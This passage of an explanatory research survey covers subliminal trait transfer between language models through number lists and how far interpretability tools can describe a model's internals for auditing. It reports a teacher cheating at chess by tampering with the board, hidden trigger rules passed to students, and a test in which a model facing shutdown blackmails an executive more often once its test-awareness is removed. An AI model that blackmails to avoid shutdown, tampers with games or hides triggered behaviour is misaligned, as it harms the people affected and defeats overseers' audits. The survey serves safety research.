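where η is the step size and the loss is half the squared difference between the outputs. To find out whether the step goes towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ entry by entry and add up the products. The result is η · ‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. The step therefore never leads away from the teacher, whatever the input. At worst it leads sideways, when the teacher's change does not affect its outputs on that input.

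The theorem does not determine how much of a trait a student will pick up after thousands of steps. In the digit network, Madl found that the angle between the student's first step and the teacher's total change predicts this with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The theorem also does not directly cover the owl experiment, because a teacher with a system prompt has exactly the same parameters as the student, so Δ is zero. A further argument is needed to connect the prompt to a change in parameters.

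### Where the signal is in the data

One early explanation, by Zur and colleagues in 2025, is token entanglement. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing its last activation with a direction for that token. There are far more tokens than numbers in the activation, so the directions have to overlap, as they do under superposition. Raising the score of "owl" can therefore also raise the score of "087". On this account, a teacher that favours owls writes "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student that learns to do the same also raises its score for "owl". Zur and colleagues found that putting "087" in a model's prompt can make the model favour owls.

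Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled numbers and the preference still passed to the student, as Blank and colleagues recount, which suggests that entanglement is not the full explanation. They found the signal instead in what they call divergence tokens, the few places in a list where an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher would write different things. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss mostly removes the effect. This shows where the signal is, but doesn't explain why writing one digit rather than another should make a student like owls.

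Entanglement does seem to matter in a different kind of experiment. Madl gave teachers a preference for a name that is a single token, then removed that token from the students' training loss. The students' probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier value. The teachers had also raised the probabilities of tokens whose directions overlap with the name's, and the students learned from those. When Madl edited the name's direction to remove its overlap with these neighbours, the effect collapsed. Random edits of the same size made no difference. However, the neighbours are often words related in meaning to the name, whereas three-digit numbers have no such relation to owls.

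Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measured how much signal a single list contains. For a list r written in reply to a prompt p, they define the preference gap as

log P(r | trait prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p),

where the average is over several neutral system prompts. The gap can be negative for any one list, but its average over the teacher's own lists cannot be. This average is the same distance that Melamed and colleagues used to compare readable prompts with gibberish.

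Tiny differences in probability can add up to a strong signal, as the 100 weak numbers did in the worked example of non-robust features. If the owl prompt made each list only 1% more likely, a reader could not identify the prompt from any single list. But 10,000 such lists together would be 1.01^10,000, or about 10^43, times as likely with the owl prompt as without it, so someone who could calculate the probabilities would have no doubt about the source.

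The measurements roughly fit this picture. A list's gap was only weakly correlated with how far one training step on it moved the student towards the trait (0.05 to 0.27). Liu and colleagues then sorted the lists into ten groups by gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Some of that increase comes from averaging, which reduces the noise in individual lists. In Qwen, students trained on lists with larger gaps also preferred owls more strongly, but in Llama, a model from Meta, only the student trained on the group with the largest gaps stood out in its preference for owls.

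### One direction in the model

Blank and colleagues proposed in June 2026 that the student learns a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when someone adds it to the model's activations. They calculate two such vectors:

v_teacher = average of [ activation with the trait prompt − activation with a neutral prompt ]

v_student = average of [ student's activation − original model's activation ]

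Both averages are over number prompts, and the second uses a neutral system prompt throughout. If a system prompt acts on the model mainly by adding one vector, its effect is much like that of a small change in the parameters. This would provide the step missing from the theorem.

The theory also explains how meaningless numbers can carry a meaningful trait. Adding a cat vector to a model's activations makes the model talk about cats. It also slightly changes which digits the model writes, in ways that depend on how that particular network is arranged internally. The filter removes the talk about cats but leaves the altered digits. A student can match these digits by learning a similar vector, which then makes it talk about cats too. A model with a different internal arrangement would need some other change to produce the same digits.

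This makes several predictions, and Blank and colleagues tested them on small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families:

- The vector should be able to replace the prompt. When they added v_teacher to a model with no trait prompt, the lists it wrote still passed on the preference. When they kept the prompt but removed v_teacher from the activations, nearly all of the effect disappeared.
- The student should learn the same vector. As training went on, the student's change came to point in much the same direction as v_teacher, whereas for a student trained on ordinary numbers the similarity stayed at about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Undoing the student's change along v_student removed over half of its preference.
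- Traits that no vector can produce should not transfer. Across 16 animals, the correlation between how well a vector could produce the preference and how well the student acquired it was 0.75. Vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students did not acquire these preferences.

Blank and colleagues do not claim that one vector explains every case. In the digit network, the student's accuracy stayed near 10% when training changed only the constants that a vector could replace.

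A larger problem came in August 2026 from *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026), which compared teachers given a system prompt with teachers that had a vector added directly. Students of the teachers with an added vector learned that vector at the layer where it had been added. Students of prompted teachers liked their teacher's favourite animal at least as much, but their activations did not shift along the animal's vector. This could be because the two research groups calculated their vectors differently. Hadley and Gultepe took their cat vector from the request "Tell me about cat", not from the prompt that gave the teacher its trait.

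Their next experiment is harder to dismiss. They froze the student's parameters and trained only a steering vector on the number lists, so training could find whichever vector worked best. When the lists came from prompted teachers, it found no vector that reliably passed on the preference. Hadley and Gultepe worked with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, neither of which Blank and colleagues used for their main tests, so the answer may differ between models.

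### An artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning. It leaves each of the model's weight matrices W₀ as it is and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here α sets the size of the correction and r is its rank. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million entries, but a rank-8 correction to it has only 16,000 adjustable numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argues that subliminal learning is a side effect of this restriction. A student with few numbers to adjust cannot memorise how often the teacher writes each digit, so it may learn a shortcut that also changes which animal it prefers. If so, the preference should fade as the rank grows and disappear under full fine-tuning, which adjusts every parameter.

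It largely did. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B named the teacher's favourite animal, before training and after training at different ranks.

| Animal | Before | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 71.9% | 6.5% |
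| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 13.5% | 0.9% |

The effect was also fragile because it apparently depended on the student being told that it was Qwen. Qwen's standard system prompt begins by telling the model this, and the students received the prompt in both training and testing. When Nief and colleagues left it out of the test, the wolf preference at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Applying the LoRA correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in the prompt restored most of the effect. Applying it everywhere except at that word produced very little.

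The two June papers partly support each other. Both found that full fine-tuning on a prompted teacher's numbers did not pass on the preference. Nief and colleagues also found that at ranks below 64, a single direction within the LoRA correction was enough to produce most of the effect, roughly as the steering-vector theory predicts.

Blank and colleagues and Nief and colleagues disagree about the role of the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent uses the same step size for every parameter, while Adam, the usual choice for language models, adjusts the step size for each one. Blank and colleagues report that plain gradient descent does not transmit the preference, even when it lowers the loss as far as Adam does. They attribute this to a few parameters with very large gradients, which drown out the weak signal. Nief and colleagues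 report that plain gradient descent works about as well as Adam, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this result using Nief and colleagues' settings.

Results for Llama 3.1 8B differ even more. Nief and colleagues saw almost no subliminal learning in it, whereas Hadley and Gultepe found that students trained on data from prompted teachers named the target animal nearly 100% of the time. Both groups used LoRA, but Hadley and Gultepe trained on 30,000 lists instead of 10,000 and searched for the training settings that worked best. Failures to find the effect, including those under full fine-tuning, are therefore weak evidence that it cannot occur.

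"Artefact" seems too strong for other reasons. Training the digit network adjusts all its parameters, and the effect is large there. Blank and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning passed on traits such as talking like a pirate, although less well than LoRA did, when they had steered the teacher with a strong vector and collected 100,000 lists. The most consistent results come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. Nief and colleagues do show that the strength of the effect in small open models depends heavily on details unrelated to the trait.

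### A feature of the world or a fingerprint?

The number lists resemble the relabelled pictures that Ilyas and colleagues used in 2019. A person would say that neither dataset could teach what it does teach. Both come from a trained network, so Wallace's view that the new network is copying an old one applies to each.

The relabelled pictures and the number lists differ in which models can learn from them. Networks of five architectures learned to recognise real photographs by training on the relabelled pictures, so the patterns in those pictures must have some connection with dogs and cats outside any network. Even a smaller model from the same family does not pick up the trait from the number lists, and a student that does pick it up has learned nothing true about owls. Certain digits do predict that an owl-loving copy of this model wrote the list. They would be a useful feature for that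 label by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, but the label is a fact about only one network.

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the link between animals and numbers is meaningful. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If so, damaging the model's learned associations should weaken the transfer. They added random noise to the parameters and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama. This suggests that accidental connections carry the trait, because noise would create more of them. However, they tried only one kind of noise, and the result does not prove that accidental connections are responsible in the undamaged model.

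The lists are therefore more like Nakkiran's pictures than like the relabelled pictures that classifiers did learn from. Nakkiran's alterations fooled one network, but new classifiers learned nothing from them. Those classifiers started from different random values than the attacked network, and the theorem suggests that one with the same starting values might have learned something.

Some hidden traits, however, can pass between models from different companies. Draganov and colleagues found this with biases such as a fondness for Britain or Catholicism. A teacher model with the bias wrote short answers to ordinary questions, and they fine-tuned models on those answers after deleting every explicit mention of the subject. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, looked for the reason in the text. They converted each answer into a list of numbers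 representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for an unbiased model's answer to the same question, and averaged the differences over the dataset. Then they checked which of several hundred topics came closest to that average.

With an unbiased copy of the teacher for comparison, the 20 closest words included one related to the bias for 97% of the biased datasets, with false alarms in 7% of cases. When only other models were available for comparison, the figures were 57% and 11%. In another version of the test, the words closest to GPT-4.1's pro-British answers included "telly", "bloke" and "chap". The signal is ordinary meaning, but each answer contains too little of it for people to detect. They can name it once a program has added it up across the answers.

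Other cases lie in between. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a biased teacher paraphrase ordinary text faithfully. Of five animal preferences, students trained on the paraphrases acquired two strongly, two weakly and one not at all. The researchers read the samples their checks flagged, but they did not have people confirm that the paraphrases were faithful, so some trace of the animals may have remained in the wording. Madl's single-token preferences can pass between models without a shared start, because different models arrange the directions of related words in similar ways. Training an unrelated model on the same data is therefore a useful test. If that model picks up the trait, the signal is probably related to meaning, and a search of the text may find it.

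### What the student acquires

People can usually understand the trait a student acquires, even when the numbers that taught it mean nothing to them. "Prefers cats" and "gives harmful answers" are ordinary human concepts, and the student shows them when asked the right question. But the obvious name for a trait can be slightly wrong. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and from teachers that hated them. Both groups of students acquired the concept of cats rather than an opinion about them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named the cat 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the original model.

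This was not true of every trait. Students called crimson their favourite colour 65% of the time when the teacher loved it and 3% of the time when the teacher hated it. In the same study, training on numbers also changed how the students represented pictures. In 53 of 56 students, activations for unrelated images moved towards those for images of the trait. A trait that was invisible in the data can therefore be visible inside the model, and some auditing methods look for it there by comparing the model before and after training.

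Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Owls* whether students can also acquire traits more complicated than a simple, harmless preference for an animal. One teacher cheated in a chess environment where a model can win only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the board. Students trained on this teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered to cheat. Another teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for no prompts with men's names or without names.

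Dubiński and colleagues trained these students on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, so the students had information that a reader of the lists would never see. The French rule also passed to a student trained on the numbers alone, but this took 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the student followed the rule at most 17.0% of the time.

A trait may also match no human concept. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues created a small network with 420 random parameters that turns four whole numbers into four others, and trained a teacher to imitate it. The teacher then wrote word lists and answers to everyday requests, and the researchers removed all digits and every word connected with the task from these texts. When a student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for the texts, its answers explained 38% of the variation in the random network's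 outputs, compared with 27% for the best linear formula fitted to the correct answers. The answers of a student trained only on the words explained none of the variation, although this student learned to reply with four numbers, which the original model almost never did.

The random mapping also tests the idea that one vector is enough. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector directly on the task. It matched the student on the kind of input it was trained on, explaining 39% of the variation. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector explained only 11%, while the student still explained 29%. The student had learned something that a single vector could not reproduce. People have no word for the mapping, although its 420 parameters describe it exactly. An auditor looking inside the student for familiar concepts would have no name to search for, and would need to know which four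 numbers to type in to notice that the student had learned anything.

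## How much of a language model's internal activity can be described in human concepts?

The random mapping that Dubiński and colleagues taught a student was an artificial case, so it doesn't show how much of an ordinary model's activity lacks a name. Estimates for ordinary models differ widely. In October 2026, one researcher estimated that only 2% to 4% of a large language model's neurons remain unexplained, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Three months earlier, researchers at Anthropic had found that the concepts a model is ready to put into words account for at most 10% of the variation in its activations. These figures can both be right because they measure different things, but neither is the share that an auditor needs.

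### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

For several years, most attempts to describe a language model's activity in human concepts used sparse autoencoders rather than individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary of learned directions. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

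A typical sparse autoencoder computes

z = σ(Wᵀx + b) and x̂ = Dz,

where x is the model's activation and x̂ is the reconstruction. The list z gives the strength of every dictionary entry, and each column of D is the direction of one entry. W and b determine when an entry switches on, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. In the version that Anthropic used, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths in z).

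The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which raises the loss for every entry in use, and λ sets by how much. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of entries at once, and a list that long would be no easier to read than the activation itself.

The penalty distorts the reconstruction, by an amount that is easy to calculate if the directions are at right angles. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder sets each feature's strength 0.1 below its true value and drops any feature whose true strength is under 0.1. Suppose an activation contains one feature at strength 1 and 50 others at strength 0.05. The autoencoder gives the strong one a strength of 0.9 and drops the other 50. By the usual measure this is a good reconstruction, since it accounts for 88% of the activation's squared length. But if a later layer adds up all 51 features,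 the true total is 3.5, and the reconstruction gives a total of 0.9, which is 26% of the true one.

Researchers sometimes call the part of a model's activity that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct "dark matter". Some of it may be noise, and some may be faint features that matter only together, like the 100 weak numbers in the worked example about image classifiers. Researchers cannot use the labels to tell the two apart, because the leftover part has no entries to label.

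Larger dictionaries leave less out, but nobody knows how large one would have to be to leave nothing out. In 2024 Anthropic trained a dictionary of about 34 million entries on activity from the middle of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and judged it to be orders of magnitude short of a complete set. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* adds that no one has precisely defined a complete set.

The penalty can also make an entry miss some examples of its concept. Suppose that "begins with S" and "snake" are two internal features at right angles, and that the word "snake" activates both at strength 1. Using a separate entry for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points halfway between them reconstructs the activation exactly at a strength of 1.41, with a penalty of only 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "snake" entry that includes the initial letter, and the "begins with S"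 entry does not activate on "snake". Researchers call this absorption. Similarly, an entry for deception could fail to activate on one common kind of deception because a more specific entry had absorbed it.

The dictionary depends on the tool as well as the model. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites several studies in which repeated training runs produced different dictionaries. In the paper's own experiments on a small language model, the autoencoder's design affected how much the directions of entries that are active together overlap. Two auditors examining the same model could therefore search different dictionaries.

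### How entries get their labels

People cannot read through millions of entries, so language models write most of the labels. A program collects passages in which an entry is active and prompts a language model to describe what the passages have in common. A language model then uses only this description to predict how active the entry will be on other passages. The correlation between the predicted and actual activity is the entry's interpretability score.

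This score measures how well the label fits the text that activates an entry, not what the entry does to the model's output. It can be high even when the label is incomplete, because a few unusual passages barely affect a correlation over many ordinary ones. For example, a label based on passages about coffee could score high even though it omits that the entry also responds to coffins.

Researchers can also test an entry by changing its strength. If it represents a concept, turning it up should bring that concept into the output. When Anthropic set a "transit infrastructure" entry to five times its highest normal value, Claude's advice on getting to a nearby shop changed from walking to walking across the bridge. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* repeated this kind of experiment on Llama 3.1 with publicly available autoencoders. The basic effect appeared again, but it was sensitive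 to the layer, the strength of the change and the context. Entries on similar themes were also hard to tell apart. Anthropic has cautioned that its own entries may have further meanings when they activate weakly.

Researchers have obtained plausible labels from sparse autoencoders trained on the activations of networks whose parameters were still random. Such a network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on the words it receives. An entry in the autoencoder's dictionary may therefore respond to one group of words, and a labelling program can describe that group correctly. A sensible label is evidence that an entry responds to something in the text, but it is much weaker evidence that the model has learned the concept, and no evidence that the model uses it.

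### The case that neurons are already legible

By 2026 several groups had returned to analyzing neurons directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the entries of an autoencoder do, so a separate autoencoder may be unnecessary.

A neuron in a modern language model computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them through a gate that mostly blocks negative values, and multiplies the two results. It multiplies a fixed output vector by this product and adds the result to the activation that later layers read. The product can be positive or negative, and the two signs can occur on different texts, so researchers often count them separately, as the neuron's two poles.

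In October 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B do one main job, though many also respond to a few closely connected things. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2% to 4% make no sense yet. Estimates from 2023 were far lower. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a one-layer model that Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

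Cammarata credits better tools and models for part of the change. He also argues that researchers misread many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step was small, but someone who saw only the trained neuron would call the mixture arbitrary. In InceptionV1, an old image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were.

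The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on the criteria used. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. That could be one job or three, depending on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broad a job may be. Hindsight can also mislead people, because once they see what a neuron responded to, they can often think of a theme that connects the examples.

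Cammarata's colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire reduced this risk by testing predictions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

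Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped each neuron's activations accordingly. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for almost all of the neuron's effect. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a judge model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. Activations simulated from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off, though only where the neuron was strongly active. Passages written using the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

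The last of these results is impressive, because a vague or accidental description would be unlikely to produce record-breaking passages. The 95% figure is less impressive, because distinguishing text on the subject that most activates a neuron from random text is much easier than predicting when the neuron will activate. Suppose that a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and that the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that strongly activate it and 5% of those that don't. In ordinary text, only about 2% of the passages the judge flagged would then strongly activate the neuron.

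Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. They used a tool called the J-lens to translate neurons' output vectors into words, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Even a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can make the same contribution each time. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B helps to produce "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel.

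This neuron makes sense, but its existing label, an automated description of what activates it, is no use because it does not mention John. So a count of neurons that people could understand with enough effort can include neurons without correct labels. The 1% figure also depends on the J-lens, which translates everything into words from the model's vocabulary, so the count could have missed a second contribution that matched no word.

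In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used labelled neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So the classifiers learned something about harmful text from the examples that the chosen neurons did not supply.

### Larger models and stranger texts

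Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many of each model's most active neurons must be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table shows the results for families of dense models, which have no mixture-of-experts layers.

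| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. As Gemma 3 models get larger, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed grows about 20-fold. A small percentage of mysterious neurons could therefore be a large number. If Cammarata's 2% to 4% held for the 187,000 neurons that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model needs, then on each token between 3,700 and 7,500 of them would make no sense.

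The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons activated most strongly on a small number of distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sent them. Grouping the same tokens with a simple clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the grouping. inneratom-ai have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, but they found that it keeps about 18% of its active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when the count includes an always-active expert that the original experiment had left untouched. These results don't refute the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, which the group plans to test separately.

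A neuron may also look more or less legible depending on the texts researchers examine. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues this without experiments and lists kinds of text worth testing, including gibberish, system prompts, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and prompts containing a new pattern that the model has to learn as it reads.

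Descriptions based on readable text may not hold for gibberish. Kervadec and colleagues found that gibberish prompts and readable ones activate rather different sets of neurons, although they studied much older and smaller models. Tigges and colleagues used passages written for the purpose to show that a description can hold beyond the text it came from. But those passages tested roles that the researchers already knew about, and writing better examples of a known role would not reveal an unknown one.

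### What a model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2026, separates the concepts that a model could readily report from everything else in its activations. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The J-lens finds these concepts by measuring what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Researchers make a small change to the activation h at one layer and calculate how the activation near the end of the network changes, both at the same token and at later ones. They average the results over a thousand prompts:

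J = average of [ change in the final activation ÷ change in h ]

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

J is a table of numbers, with one row and one column for each number in an activation. W is the table the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The norm function rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging picks out words that the activation could lead to in many contexts and not just in one. When the model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

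This method gives every token in the vocabulary a direction. The researchers define the J-space part of an activation as the best approximation of that activation using a small number of these directions, usually at most 25.

To test whether the model uses a concept, researchers replaced the direction that represents it with the direction for another concept. In a question where the model had to think of "spider" as an unstated middle step, swapping in "ant" changed the answer from 8 legs to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps changed the answer as intended 70% of the time. Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" also changed which sport the model said it was thinking of.

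The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation, which these swaps do not show. Without using the J-lens, they built a vector for each concept from the model's average activation just before it answered a request to talk about that concept. They split each vector into its J-space part, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder, then scaled both parts to the same size. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space.

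Many other abilities hardly depend on the J-space. In one experiment, researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

Another experiment used passages with lines of similar length. When the model only had to continue a passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks. The model evidently keeps track of line length in both cases, but it puts the number into a form it can report only when the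 task requires it.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token. In the test that covered the most layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken middle step fell almost to zero, but scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative barely changed. Anthropic therefore describes the J-space as uninvolved in most of what a language model does, including fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts.

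The J-space is small by three measures. About 25 of its directions are typically active at once. They account for at most 10% of the variance in activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. At most about 15% of the entries in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary line up with the J-space and do more than predict the next word.

People can name some of the things that the model represents but is not ready to put into words, so these figures do not mean that 85% or 90% of the activity is beyond human concepts. Line length, for example, is an ordinary concept. One dictionary entry outside the J-space is for the variable in a loop that counts down, and another is for the first digit of a page range in a citation. A sentence in the past tense strongly activates a probe for tense, while the word "past" stays far down the J-lens ranking.

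Some of the J-space is also hard to read. Each direction stands for one token, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". At some positions, the researchers cannot make sense of the top words and do not know whether this is due to noise, a concept without a one-token name, or something they fail to recognise. One extension of the method describes activations in short phrases instead of single tokens. On the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, ten phrases explained 31% of the variance on average, after a rescaling that makes the figure hard to compare with the 10%.

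The J-space can still contain what an auditor most wants to find. In one test, the model reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appear in the lens before the model writes anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Awareness of being tested was one cause of its good behaviour, though in most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

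The paper does not conclude that watching the J-space is enough. If the model can break lines without using the J-space, a bad habit that training has reinforced often enough might also run without it.

### Why none of these figures is coverage

An auditor would like to know a vocabulary's coverage, meaning the share of a model's behaviour-relevant internal activity that the vocabulary can describe. If the concern is blackmail, activity should count in proportion to its effect on whether the model commits blackmail. The published figures instead count neurons or dictionary entries, or measure variance, and give each unit the same weight regardless of its effect on behaviour.

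The J-space experiments show that such a count can be badly misleading. The J-space holds 6% to 7% of a concept's variance but carries nearly all of the effect on what the model reports. It seems to carry none of the effect when the model breaks lines. Coverage therefore has to be measured separately for each behaviour.

Labels also fit strong activations best. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when they are strongly active, which is reassuring about ordinary text. But they measured influence by the average loss, which rare behaviour hardly affects. Suppose the average loss is 2 and one kind of text makes up one token in 10,000. If removing the weak activations raised the loss on that text from 2 to 7, the average would rise by only 0.025%. The model could have lost the ability to handle such text, and this would be easy to miss in a total increase of 2.9%.

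Auditors who read a random sample of passages can also miss a neuron's rare roles. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "tornado" role. If auditors read 10,000 randomly chosen passages and find no second role for a neuron, they can be 95% confident only that any such role occurs in fewer than about 3 passages in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could still use the role in 30,000 of them. A trigger that someone has planted would be rarer still and might never appear in an ordinary sample.

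A complete account of a model's parts and their interactions would solve this, but fewer researchers are now attempting one. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team has since shifted its priorities towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

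Auditors can make a narrower measurement by removing everything their vocabulary connects with one behaviour and seeing how much that behaviour changes. In the Transformer Circuits Thread paper, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, which also made it less deceptive when nobody interrupted. They then removed the J-lens directions for 63 related tokens. The model's score on a deception test, where lower is better, rose from 0.05 to 0.23, which undid only part of the improvement. The rest may depend on concepts missing from their list, or on changes that the lens cannot detect.

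## Can auditing cope with features that have no name?

When researchers removed every J-lens direction they had linked to an improvement in a model's honesty, part of the improvement remained. An auditor can give the unexplained part a name, use methods that don't need one, or try to prevent the problem next time by training models that rely on familiar features. Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself looks most promising for features that recent training has added, but it cannot find anything that both versions share.

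### Training models to use features people share

Tiny changes to a picture make almost no difference to people, and adversarial training builds this fact about human vision into the loss. The network learns to ignore such changes too, and people can more easily recognise the features it still uses.

The pictures from the filtering experiment of Ilyas and colleagues are a direct sign that robust networks have representations that are easier for people to interpret. Pictures made with a robust network resembled the ones whose activations they had to match, while those made with a standard network mostly still looked like the unrelated pictures they started from. Engstrom and colleagues made the general case in a separate 2019 paper. Researchers can search for a picture that produces a given activation in a robust network, and it will often show something recognisable.

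This legibility lowers accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers still don't categorise pictures as people do, which is a larger problem. For example, a robust network may still use grass to recognise frogs, because no tiny change to a picture can remove a green background. An auditor of a robust classifier has fewer invisible patterns to worry about but can't assume that a person would use the visible ones.

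Language models have no settled equivalent. The natural version would train the model on whichever meaning-preserving rewrite of a text raises its loss most, but a program would have to search for such rewrites and check that each one keeps the meaning. Developers train language models on hostile prompts, and some methods disturb the activations instead of the words, but the usual aim is to keep the model refusing harmful requests. Training for that aim does not reward the model for having internal features that people can name. A model that ignored everything a paraphrase can change would also lose cues it needs for legitimate work, such as editing a letter without altering the writer's style.

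### Concept bottlenecks and what leaks through them

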